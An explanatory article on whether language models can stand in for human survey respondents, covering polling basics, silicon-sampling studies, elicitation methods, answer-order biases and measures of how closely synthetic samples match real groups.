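# Synthetic public opinion: can language models stand in for the views of partisan and demographic groups?

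## What a synthetic respondent is and what polls measure

Synthetic public opinion is the practice of asking a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer survey questions in the role of some person or group, and treating its answers as an estimate of what real people think. Suppose a researcher wants to know how Republican women in Ohio see the president. The researcher gives the model a description of a 45-year-old white woman who lives in Ohio, has a high school diploma, earns $50,000 to $75,000 a year, leans conservative and votes Republican. The researcher then asks whether this woman approves or disapproves of the way Donald Trump is handling his job, and lists the permitted answers, which run from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", plus "don't know". The model answers "Somewhat approve".

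The simulated survey-taker is called a synthetic respondent, and the description is called its persona. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, used nearly this wording in a test for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of human respondents and so has a commercial interest in the result. Morris took 1,500 people who had answered a Verasight poll in June 2025, wrote each one's actual traits into the template, randomized the order of the answers and sent the model a separate request for each person. Like the poll, the output had 1,500 rows, each with an age, a state, a party and an opinion. Lisa Argyle and colleagues published the first study of this kind in 2023. The method is usually called silicon sampling, though Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* also lists the names "synthetic sampling" and "synthetic audiences". When the description draws on detailed data about one real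 person, such as an interview or many earlier survey answers, the result is called a digital twin.

Nobody can check the Ohio woman's answer, because she does not exist. *How Trump's approval rating changed 4 weeks after midterm loss* (Stanton, 2026) gives the national polling average for December 1, 2026 as 38.1 percent approval and 59.5 percent disapproval. *Donald Trump's approval rating plunges among right-wing voters* (McFall, 2026) reports that 73 percent of the users whom the civic app ActiVote classes as right-wing approved in November and 22 percent disapproved. "Somewhat approve" is therefore a plausible answer for such a woman, though roughly one in five people with her politics would disapprove. Only a whole sample of synthetic answers can be right or wrong, and only when compared with some account of what the real group thinks, which in practice usually means a poll.

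### How a poll works

A poll starts from a population, which is everyone whose opinion the pollster wants to know, such as all adults in the United States. Asking all of them would cost too much, so the pollster invites a random sample, chosen so that nearly everyone has a known chance of being included. Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, does this by post. For the panel behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), recruiters mailed letters to random addresses from a Postal Service list and asked for the adult in each household with the next birthday. Opt-in polls instead take whoever signs up through an advertisement or a rewards site. Their errors can be twice as large on average as those of random-sample polls, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at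 Pew, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that the two kinds of poll may still agree on questions such as all adults' approval of the president.

Most people invited to take part in polls don't respond. In February 2026, 87 percent of the panel members Pew contacted answered, but the response rate falls to 3 percent when it includes everyone who turned down the original letter or later dropped out. Nonresponse biases a poll only when the people who refuse think differently from those who accept, as they often do. College graduates are more likely than others to take surveys, and in the Trump era Republicans have become a little less likely than Democrats to take part, which Pew considers one likely reason polls underestimated Trump's support in 2016 and 2020.

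Pollsters use weighting to correct what they can in an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that half of a sample has a degree when only 35 percent of the population does. Each graduate then counts as 0.7 of a person (35 divided by 50) and each non-graduate as 1.3 (65 divided by 50). If 30 percent of the graduates and 45 percent of the non-graduates approve of the president, weighting raises estimated approval from 37.5 percent to about 40 percent. The correction assumes that the non-graduates who answer resemble those who do not, and pollsters cannot test that from the sample alone. The final figure for the whole population is called the topline. A figure for one part of it, such as independents or Black adults, is a subgroup estimate, and pollsters publish these in tables called crosstabs.

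Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by the luck of the draw. The margin of sampling error puts a size on that luck: in 95 samples out of 100, the estimate should land within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* at one half, where the margin is widest, 1,000 people give 3.1 points and 100 people give 9.8. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. And a subgroup has only its own members to draw on, however large the poll around it. AAPOR's *Measuring Sub-Group Preferences* (2022), a guide for journalists from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, works this through for a statewide poll:

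| Group | People interviewed | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | ±3 |
| Republicans | 400 | ±5 |
| Independents | 240 | ±6 |
| African Americans | 120 | ±9 |
| People with no religion | 100 | ±10 |
| Hispanics | 60 | ±13 |
| Jews | 20 | ±22 |

Comparisons between groups are even less precise. The gap between Republicans and independents in this poll has a margin of error of almost 8 points (the square root of 5² + 6²), so if a synthetic sample seems to exaggerate that gap by 6 points, the difference may only be sampling error in the human figures. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that weighting widens the margins further. Polls also contain errors because some people have no chance of being selected, some misread the question, and many never reply. Pew Research Center estimates that the average total error of a poll is close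 to twice what the stated margin implies.

AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) restricts the margin of sampling error to polls in which each participant had a known chance of selection, so it does not apply to synthetic samples. For 100,000 synthetic respondents, the formula would give a margin of 0.3 points, but this would only measure how close the sample comes to the model's own long-run average, not how close that average is to public opinion. In a further Verasight test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7 when the number of synthetic respondents rose from 500 to 5,000.

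### Stated and revealed opinion

An answer to a survey question is a stated opinion, which often differs from the opinion a person reveals through conduct, such as a vote, a post on social media or a choice in an experiment. Roughly a third of eligible Americans do not vote in presidential elections, but pollsters struggle to identify them in advance because people misjudge their own future behaviour and feel some pressure to say that they will vote. Some respondents also say they are registered to vote when they are not.

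In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) distinguishes election results from poll results. Ballots can be counted, so a forecast of the count can turn out right or wrong. The percentage of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is much less real, because no one can count it directly. This distinction affects what a successful test of a synthetic sample shows. If the sample matches a poll, it has reproduced what people tell pollsters, including their overstated turnout. If it matches an election result, the simulated answers may not be the reason, since many experts hold that presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency predict election results well without anyone asking people how they intend to vote.

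### What a language model does

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, treat a language model as a black box that takes in one string of text and puts out another. Inside the box, the model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. During pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

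A persona works by changing the text before the answer. A model might give "approve" a probability of 0.35 without a persona and 0.85 after a paragraph about a conservative Republican in Ohio (both figures are invented). The shift comes from patterns in the training text, which includes things that Republican women in Ohio have written and a great deal that journalists, opponents, novelists and pollsters have written about them. Pretraining does not separate these two kinds of text.

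The same probabilities allow one model to give thousands of different answers. In *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026), the machine learning researcher Ambuj Tewari describes two sources of this variety. Researchers can change the persona, and the model's randomness means that the same persona may answer "somewhat approve" on one run and "strongly approve" on the next. Only a comparison with real Republicans can show whether this random variation resembles disagreement among them.

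After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may follow a survey question with another survey question. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests and good replies, often with people rating the output. The model learns to follow requests and behave acceptably, so a researcher can ask it for exactly one answer from a list. But the tuning also shifts the probabilities again, toward replies that raters liked, and the raters had no reason to consider whether real voters would answer the same way.

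Finally, a model's training text stops at a date called the training cutoff. ActiVote's right-wing users gave Trump 84 percent approval in October 2026 and 73 percent in November, after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. The respondents were volunteers, 816 of them in November across all political leanings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A model with an October cutoff could have been trained on a lot of text about Republican loyalty to Trump and none about the drop. A search tool can find newer text, but only after someone has written about the change, and by then a poll has probably measured it.

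### Why people want synthetic samples

Polling has become slow and expensive because few people now respond. The Week's *How to read polls like a pro* cites Pew figures showing that the response rate for telephone surveys fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2019. Morris and colleagues estimate that 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans now complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Pollsters have to try again after each refusal, and Tewari mentions a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a 10-minute survey of 1,000 people. A model costs far less and answers at once. A commentary from Harvard's Ash Center stresses that users can also immediately ask it a dozen follow-up questions if a result looks odd. By June 2026 Gallup, one of the oldest American pollsters, had announced research into the method.

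Synthetic respondents also appeal to pollsters who study small groups. In AAPOR's statewide poll, about one adult in 17 is Hispanic, so a pollster who wanted a 3-point margin of error for Hispanics alone would need nearly 17,000 ordinary interviews or a separate, costly effort to find Hispanic respondents. Hullman and colleagues collect more ambitious proposals from the literature, such as simulating members of elites, using questionnaires too long for a human to finish, and simulating respondents from decades with no surveys. Synthetic answers must be checked against human answers, which are scarcest in these cases. Tewari also warns that models can distort the views of groups with little presence online, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that errors in Pew's own test were especially common for Republicans and Black adults.

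Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate synthetic poll. Kennedy argues that the point of polling is to ask real people, because a poll gives them a voice. Tewari compares a survey to a thermometer and says nobody would trust one that used an AI model to guess a patient's temperature. Morris and colleagues call synthetic answers predictions of opinion, not measurements. Ordinary polls are somewhat less direct than a thermometer, however. Recht points out that pollsters cannot collect truly random samples, so they already adjust their results with predictive models, and a survey with a 3 percent response rate depends heavily on those adjustments. Still, every new poll collects answers from people that can contradict the assumptions in the pollster's model, and a purely synthetic sample lacks that check.

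### Five different claims

When a company or researcher claims that a model "can simulate Republicans", the claim may be about the topline, the group, the spread of opinion within the group, particular individuals, or how opinion changes. A model that succeeds at one of these may fail at another.

A synthetic poll that matches the topline, or national figure, is only weak evidence about any group within the nation. If a country has two parties of equal size, and 80 percent of one and 10 percent of the other approve of the president, national approval is 45 percent. A model that estimates approval at 60 and 30 percent reproduces the national figure exactly but misses each party by 20 points. Morris and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own synthetic polls, where they partly cancelled in the total.

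Synthetic respondents can match a group's average even if every individual answer is wrong. If half of a group rates the president 2 out of 10 and half rates him 8, the average is 5, the same as if everyone answered 5. Recht, a computer science professor and blogger, complains that language models give the same response for every computer science professor in their forties who writes a blog.

Predicting individuals more accurately can make the spread of opinion in a group less accurate. Of the right-wing ActiVote users, 73 percent approved, 22 percent disapproved and 5 percent did neither. If a program assigned those answers at random in the same proportions, the simulated group would match the real one perfectly, but each synthetic respondent would agree with its human counterpart only 58 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.22² + 0.05²). If the program answered "approve" for everyone, agreement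 would rise to 73 percent, but the simulated group would contain no dissent.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, found this tension in data from a 2024 European Union survey about AI. They gave four language models the profiles of real respondents and, for comparison, trained conventional statistical models on the real answers. The conventional models were best at predicting individuals and came close to the true averages, but their predictions varied much less than people's answers did. Among the language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest errors about individuals, while others sometimes came closer to the real spread. Digital twins are meant to reproduce specific individuals, and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins and their humans across 164 outcomes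 (1 would be a perfect linear match, 0 no linear relationship). People's own answers also change when they are asked the same questions two weeks apart, so a fair ceiling is somewhat below 1, but still far above 0.20.

Researchers can measure a change of mind by comparing answers from the same people before and after an event, or from two similar groups, only one of which has read a campaign message. A model could be 10 points too high for both groups and still get the effect of the message right. It could also estimate opinion accurately before an event but not after it. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects in 156 published psychology and management studies. Depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the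 cases where the human participants had shown none.

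## From a group description to an answer

Anyone who produces a synthetic sample has to decide whom it should represent, how to describe each person, how to ask the question, how to get an answer from the model, and how to combine the answers. Each decision can change the final percentage, sometimes by a lot.

### Choosing the people and describing them

The work starts with a population frame, which records what kinds of people make up the population and how common each kind is. If *b* stands for a background, such as "white, 45, Republican, Ohio", the share of the population that supports a policy is

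P(support) = Σ P(support | *b*) × P(*b*)

Here P(*b*) is the share of people with background *b*, P(support | *b*) is the share of those people who support the policy, and Σ means adding up over all backgrounds. Without a persona, both quantities come from the model's training text, and the people who write on the internet do not match any electorate. Silicon sampling takes P(*b*) from a census or a good survey and leaves only P(support | *b*) to the model. This corrects the mix of people, but not the model's errors about what a group such as Ohio Republicans thinks.

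Researchers often write one persona for each respondent in an existing survey, which preserves real combinations of traits. Census records could also be used, but the US census does not collect party affiliation, which is very useful for predicting votes.

Personas come in three common formats. The simplest is a list of attributes, written as bullet points or as a sentence like the one about the Ohio woman. A first-person backstory turns each attribute into a statement, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and the model continues in the same voice. The interview format is a transcript in which the respondent has answered questions about age, race, religion and so on, and the model answers the last question.

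### The founding study

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) introduced silicon sampling and tested it on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained on text that ended in 2019. The personas came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. For each respondent, the researchers wrote a backstory with up to ten facts: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the flag, and state. They had no data on feelings about the flag or state for 2020.

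The backstory ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the model's probabilities for the next token. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that meant Trump, such as "Donald", "Trump" and "republican", and did the same for Clinton. They ignored every other token and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. To compare the result with actual votes, they counted a probability above 0.50 for the Republican as a Republican vote.

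| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The correlations are tetrachoric, a version of the usual coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. GPT-3 assigned between 85 and 89 percent of respondents to the candidate they had named. Much of this success came from easy cases, because the personas included party and ideology. Agreement was 97 percent for strong partisans in all three years, but only 74, 74 and 82 percent for weak ones. For independents who leaned toward neither party, it was 59, 62 and 53 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these people hard to predict. The correlation was highest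 for the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training text ended, so GPT-3 sorted those voters well. But its estimate of the overall vote that year was off by 6 points, the largest error of the three.

The researchers called the property they were testing algorithmic fidelity and proposed four criteria for it:

- **Social science Turing test:** people cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
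- **Backward continuity:** a reader can infer from the answer what kind of person the persona described.
- **Forward continuity:** the answer follows naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence:** traits, opinions and behaviour are related to each other as they are in human data.

"Out of One, Many" set no numerical pass mark and asked for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. To test the first two criteria, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged a mix of these and lists written by humans. The judges took 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of the GPT-3 lists to be human. They guessed the author's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of the GPT-3 lists, compared with 33 percent by chance.

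To test pattern correspondence, the researchers used the interview format with twelve questions from the 2016 survey. They gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions and had it supply the twelfth, repeating this for each question. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was related, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1. The human and simulated values differed by only 0.026 on average. But a model can reproduce the relationships between answers and still get the overall share of each answer badly wrong. The paper's appendix shows that 52 percent of the simulated voters chose "someone else" over Clinton and Trump, compared with 8 percent of the human voters. The earlier vote test could not have shown this because it counted only tokens that referred to one of the two main candidates.

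### Working from group totals alone

Silicon sampling in this form needs a row of data for every person. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *Random Silicon Sampling* that group totals can be enough. For each synthetic respondent, their program drew a race at random from the group's racial distribution, then separately drew a gender, an age, an ideology, a party and so on. They created 5,441 synthetic respondents and asked GPT-3.5 how each had voted in 2020. Over ten runs, Biden received an average of 57.4 percent, compared with 58.9 percent in the ANES. Personas copied from the real respondents were slightly less accurate, giving Biden 55.6 percent.

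Drawing each trait separately creates too many odd combinations, such as very liberal Republicans, so it is surprising that the method worked at all. It probably did because the party label almost completely determined the answer: 99.96 percent of the simulated Democrats voted for Biden and 99.2 percent of the simulated Republicans for Trump. In that case, a frame with the right numbers of Democrats and Republicans will give roughly the right total even if it gets most other things wrong. The method did much worse on ten other topics. The simulated answers were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones on only one of them, income inequality. Asked whether a family is better off if the man works and the woman stays at home, 96 percent of the synthetic respondents said it makes no difference. Sun and colleagues suspect that training GPT-3.5 to avoid harmful replies made it choose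 the most innocuous option.

### Asking the question and getting an answer

Researchers usually ask the model one question at a time, each in a new session, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found this practice in 66 of 75 preprints. They compared it with sending the whole questionnaire in one request, using GPT-5.4 and the profiles of 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore. Sending a single request cut the running time from 335 hours to 50, halved the cost, and produced answers at least as close to the human ones. Both methods came moderately close to average opinions but understated how much people differ.

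There are four main ways to elicit an answer:

- **One sampled reply.** The model chooses one option for each persona, as in the Verasight tests. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 1 the model follows its own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always gives the likeliest answer.
- **Answer-token probabilities.** The researcher reads the probability of each option directly, as in the founding study's vote test. One request yields a full distribution, but many companies reveal only the top few tokens. A chat model may also begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token carries no information about the choice.
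- **A requested distribution.** The researcher asks for percentages, such as 60 percent approve and 40 percent disapprove. The model is then producing a forecast and no longer playing a respondent.
- **Free text mapped to a scale.** The model answers in its own words, and a second request assigns the reply to one of the options. This suits the way chat models normally work, but it takes more computing and adds a step that can go wrong.

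Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight variants of these methods in 32 million simulated answers. They asked ten models that anyone can download about voting in one American and two German elections, and about social change in the United States, using seven questions for the latter. Having the model choose one answer from a fixed list generally matched individuals best. Asking it for a distribution of answers matched groups most consistently, and letting it reason first did not reliably improve results. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, also found that requested distributions were closer to human answers than repeated single replies were in 77.3 percent of 1,680 comparisons.

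Token probabilities often did poorly. For the 2025 German election, which had ten answer options, they misplaced about 30 percentage points more of the answers than requested distributions did. For the 2016 American vote, which had three options, the gap was under 3 points and could have been due to chance. The founding study's success with token probabilities may not carry over to current models, because it used GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that after instruction tuning, token probabilities no longer match the distribution of human answers well.

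### Adding up

Suppose a population consists of three groups that hold 30, 30 and 40 percent of the people, and the model's probabilities of support for some policy are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. Weighting each probability by the size of its group gives

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54

or 54 percent support. If the researcher takes each group's likeliest answer instead, everyone in the first and third groups supports the policy and everyone in the second opposes it, so support is 30 + 40 = 70 percent. The model is the same in both cases, and the 16 extra points come entirely from rounding.

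Rounding also makes the estimate unstable. If a model update lowers the third group's probability from 0.6 to 0.49, the weighted estimate falls only from 54 percent to 49.6, but the rounded estimate falls from 70 percent to 30.

Sampling one reply per synthetic respondent gives 54 percent on average if the temperature is 1. Lower temperatures push every probability toward 0 or 1. At 0.7, which Argyle and colleagues used for their interviews, 0.6 becomes 0.64 and the total rises to 55.6 percent. At temperatures close to 0, the total reaches 70 percent. When the researchers tried a temperature of 0.001, GPT-3 identified every respondent as white.

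The founding study rounds in the same way when it cuts probabilities at 0.50. This changes little for strong partisans if their probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. It matters most for people near the middle, where a tiny difference in probability decides the vote.

### Answer labels and answer order

Models also react to how the options are laid out. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, none of them later than 2024. They showed the options in many different orders and measured how often each model picked whichever option carried the letter A. For a question with *k* options,

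A-bias = P(the model picks "A") − 1/*k*

A model that chose answers only by their content would score 0, because each answer would be labeled A equally often. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in the small ones.

Once the researchers averaged over the different orders to cancel this bias, the models without instruction tuning split their answers almost equally among the options, whatever the question. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The researchers gave the models no personas, so a silicon sample may be more informative, but its answers can still depend on order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested a small model with personas and found that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

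Ahnert and colleagues measured how much more consistently larger models answer when the question format changes. They presented each question in four versions, with the options written out in full or marked by letters, and in the original or reversed order. The table shows how well the answers agreed across versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Model size is in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

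| Elicitation method | 1–3 billion | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Single choice from a fixed list | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Requested distribution | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Larger models give much steadier answers, except when researchers take the answer from the first token. Even with the best combination of model and method, some synthetic respondents change their answers when only the layout changes.

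Tests from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models, though most of these tests did not use opinion surveys. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still lean heavily toward "yes" or "no" on logic questions, and which answer they favor depends on the model. In a test of social bias, *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that moving the options changed whether the model answered or abstained on 7.8 percent of items, but using one fixed order shifted the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points. If the same is true of surveys, a stable overall result could hide many unstable individual answers.

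Telling a model that the order is random does not remove the bias, nor does asking it to reason step by step. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that for models available only through a company's servers, the only workable remedy is to ask in many orders and average the answers. It cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67 percent of the time, until the researchers averaged over all 32 versions of the prompt. Averaging over orders does not fix every effect of format. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared answers on an open scale from 0 to 100 with answers in steps of ten. The steps made the answers bunch around a few values, and the average was too low on both scales.

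### New versions and the freedom to choose settings

A company can change a hosted model during a research project. Sun and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-3.5 and warn that new training data or internal updates could skew a repeat of their study. If simulated approval falls between June and December, a pollster has to work out whether the cause was newer training text, an unrelated change to the model, or neither, and few studies have tested this kind of drift directly.

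Researchers can also try many settings and report the ones that fit. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) repeated the founding study's interview test on 500 of the 2016 respondents to examine how much the choice of settings could change the results. It varied the model, the temperature, the persona format and the amount of personal information, which gave 66 combinations, most or all of them defensible. Only 53 produced enough usable answers, because some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race.

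The correlation between the human and simulated sets of Cramér's V values was 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. Across the 53 combinations, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, so a researcher who ran only one combination could have called the method a success or a failure, depending on which one. The highest correlation came from GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test, at a temperature of 1.5 with a narrative persona. The original interview format produced only two of the ten highest correlations.

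Settings that work for one task may fail on another. In a separate test, Cummins simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one on belief in a just world and one on feelings about racial groups. The scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people, but the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. Some of this error is to be expected with so few people, since two halves of the human sample typically differed from each other by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations differed from the humans. But GPT-3.5 at the temperature that had done best in the interview test now ranked in the bottom third, even with full demographic information.

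Cummins found no sign that newer models did better than older ones. The newest models tested were small versions of GPT-5 from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 could be steadier.

Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what to estimate and which human data to use as the benchmark, then report results for every plausible combination of settings. Researchers who want to select the best combination should do so on one part of the human data and test it on the rest. This worked fairly well with the 500 election respondents, where the chosen settings scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. It failed with the 85 people, where the error in the estimated correlation grew from 0.003 to 0.381. Choosing settings responsibly therefore takes a good number of human answers, and Cummins asks whether researchers who must collect those anyway should put the effort into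 the human survey instead.

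## How resemblance to a real group is measured

A claim that a synthetic sample is "90 percent accurate" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. Measures range from the error in national totals to the similarity of whole completed questionnaires, and a sample can do well on lenient measures but fail stricter ones.

### Toplines and answer distributions

The most lenient test compares toplines. If *h* is the percentage of people who gave an answer and *m* the percentage of synthetic respondents who did, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap over *K* answers or questions:

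MAE = (1/*K*) Σ |*m* − *h*|

Merging or averaging survey answers before comparing a model with a real group can hide differences between them. Suppose people rate a policy on a four-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and 15, 35, 35 and 15 percent choose the four answers, while a model produces 0, 50, 50 and 0 percent. Merging the two supportive answers gives 50 percent support in both samples, an error of zero. The average rating is also 2.5 in both. But nobody in the simulated sample has a strong view, and the mean absolute error across the four separate answers is 15 percentage points.

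The 1-Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, compares whole distributions. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving an answer two steps along the scale costs twice as much as moving it one step. With *H* and *M* as the running totals of the human and simulated shares, the normalised version is

W = Σ |*H* − *M*| / (*K* − 1)

summed over the first *K* − 1 options, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the human running totals are 0.15, 0.50 and 0.85, and the model's are 0, 0.50 and 1. The gaps add up to 0.30, and dividing by 3 gives 0.10. Researchers often report 1 − W as a similarity, here 0.90. The score is high because 30 percent of the answers are wrong by only one step.

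The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, *q* = (*h* + *m*)/2:

JS = ½ Σ *h* log₂(*h*/*q*) + ½ Σ *m* log₂(*m*/*q*)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The Jensen–Shannon distance is its square root. In the example, the divergence is 0.17 and the distance is 0.41, which indicates a much worse match than the Wasserstein similarity does. Both Jensen–Shannon measures ignore the order of the options. If everyone in a group strongly supports a policy, a model that always answers "somewhat support" and one that always answers "strongly oppose" both have a divergence of 1, whereas their Wasserstein distances are 0.33 and 1. Papers abbreviate both the divergence and the distance as JSD, although a divergence of 0.04 corresponds to a distance of 0.20.

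*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) measured how far GPT-4.1-mini's answers to ten questions from the 2020 ANES diverged from human answers. The average divergence was 0.090 with full personas, 0.098 when the personas omitted ideology, 0.186 when they omitted both ideology and party, and 0.265 with no persona.

### Groups and the differences between them

Researchers can also apply all these measures to one group at a time, which keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling. In one of Verasight's commercial tests, Morris and colleagues found an error of about 4 points in Trump's overall approval, but errors of roughly 15 points on average for Hispanic and Black respondents and up to 30 points for small subgroups. Part of this error is sampling error in the poll. If a poll includes 60 members of an evenly split group, even a perfect model would appear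 about 5 points off on average.

Simulated answers can have a low average error and still get the differences between groups wrong. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues therefore compared simulated and real group averages using three measures: their correlation, which shows whether the groups are in the right order; their mean error; and the ratio of the simulated spread between groups to the real one. In their European data, Grok 4.1 Fast's averages for general attitudes to AI by education level had a correlation of 0.98 with the real averages. But they were off by 0.29 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the spread between groups was 3.4 times the real one. Other studies compare how well group membership explains the variation in simulated and real answers.

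da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, combine several of these ideas in one score. They used World Values Survey data from five countries on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They divided the respondents into as many as 687 cells, each with its own combination of country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The score has three parts:

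- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average normalised Wasserstein distance between the human and simulated answers in each cell.
- **Adaptability** measures whether the cells differ from each other by the right amount. If *A* is the median distance between pairs of simulated cells divided by the median distance between pairs of human cells, the score is the smaller of *A* and 1/*A*. Half and double the real variation therefore both score 0.5.
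- **Structure** measures whether the right cells differ. It is the rank correlation between the human and simulated lists of pairwise distances, with negative values counted as 0.

Population Fidelity = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

Because the parts are multiplied, a model that fails completely on one of them scores 0 overall. The researchers tested 164 combinations of model version, question and elicitation method, mostly with open models of 2 to 31 billion parameters, many of them fine-tuned. Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure 0.06. Even with perfect adaptability, those two values would give a score of only 0.37. The models' answers varied between groups, but the variation was almost unrelated to which real groups differ. The human cells are samples, so a second survey of real people would also score below 1 on structure, but sampling error is unlikely to explain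 a value so close to 0.

### Relationships between answers

Social scientists often care less about percentages than about what goes with what, such as whether education predicts belief in false claims. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested this with a 2020 survey of 1,466 South Koreans about COVID-19. They calculated how well each person told true claims from false ones, then correlated that ability with twelve traits, first in the human data and then in the simulated data. To compare the two lists of correlations, *x* and *y*, they used Lin's concordance coefficient:

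CCC = 2 Cov(*x*, *y*) / [Var(*x*) + Var(*y*) + (mean of *x* − mean of *y*)²]

An ordinary correlation can be perfect even when every simulated value is twice the real one, whereas the concordance coefficient reaches 1 only if the values are equal. Choi and colleagues also report how many simulated relationships have the right sign and their average size relative to the real ones. When the model rated all 36 claims in one request, the average size was nearly right, at 1.07 times the real one, but only 7 of the 12 signs were correct, close to the number expected by chance. When it rated one claim at a time, 10 signs were correct, but the correlations were on average 1.48 times as strong as the real ones. The same comparison works for regression coefficients, which estimate the effect of one trait while holding the others fixed.

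A looser test compares only which traits matter most. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues ranked traits by how much worse a regression predicted the answers without each one. Every synthetic sample shared at least seven of its top ten traits with the real data. The rankings can match even if a trait is linked to opposite opinions in the synthetic and real data.

### Individuals

Individual accuracy is the share of synthetic respondents who give exactly the same answer as their human counterparts. On a long scale, this measure counts a near miss as a complete failure, so researchers also report the average error in scale points. Some studies divide accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers.

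Accuracy also rewards false certainty, as when a program answers "approve" for all of ActiVote's right-wing users. Two other scores correct this by grading the probabilities a model gives to all the answers. Log-loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. The Brier score is

Brier = Σ (*p* − *y*)²

summed over the options, where *y* is 1 for the actual answer and 0 for the rest. Lower is better on both. A model that predicts "approve" with certainty for everyone has an average Brier score of 0.54 among the ActiVote users, and one that gives the true percentages (73, 22 and 5) has 0.42.

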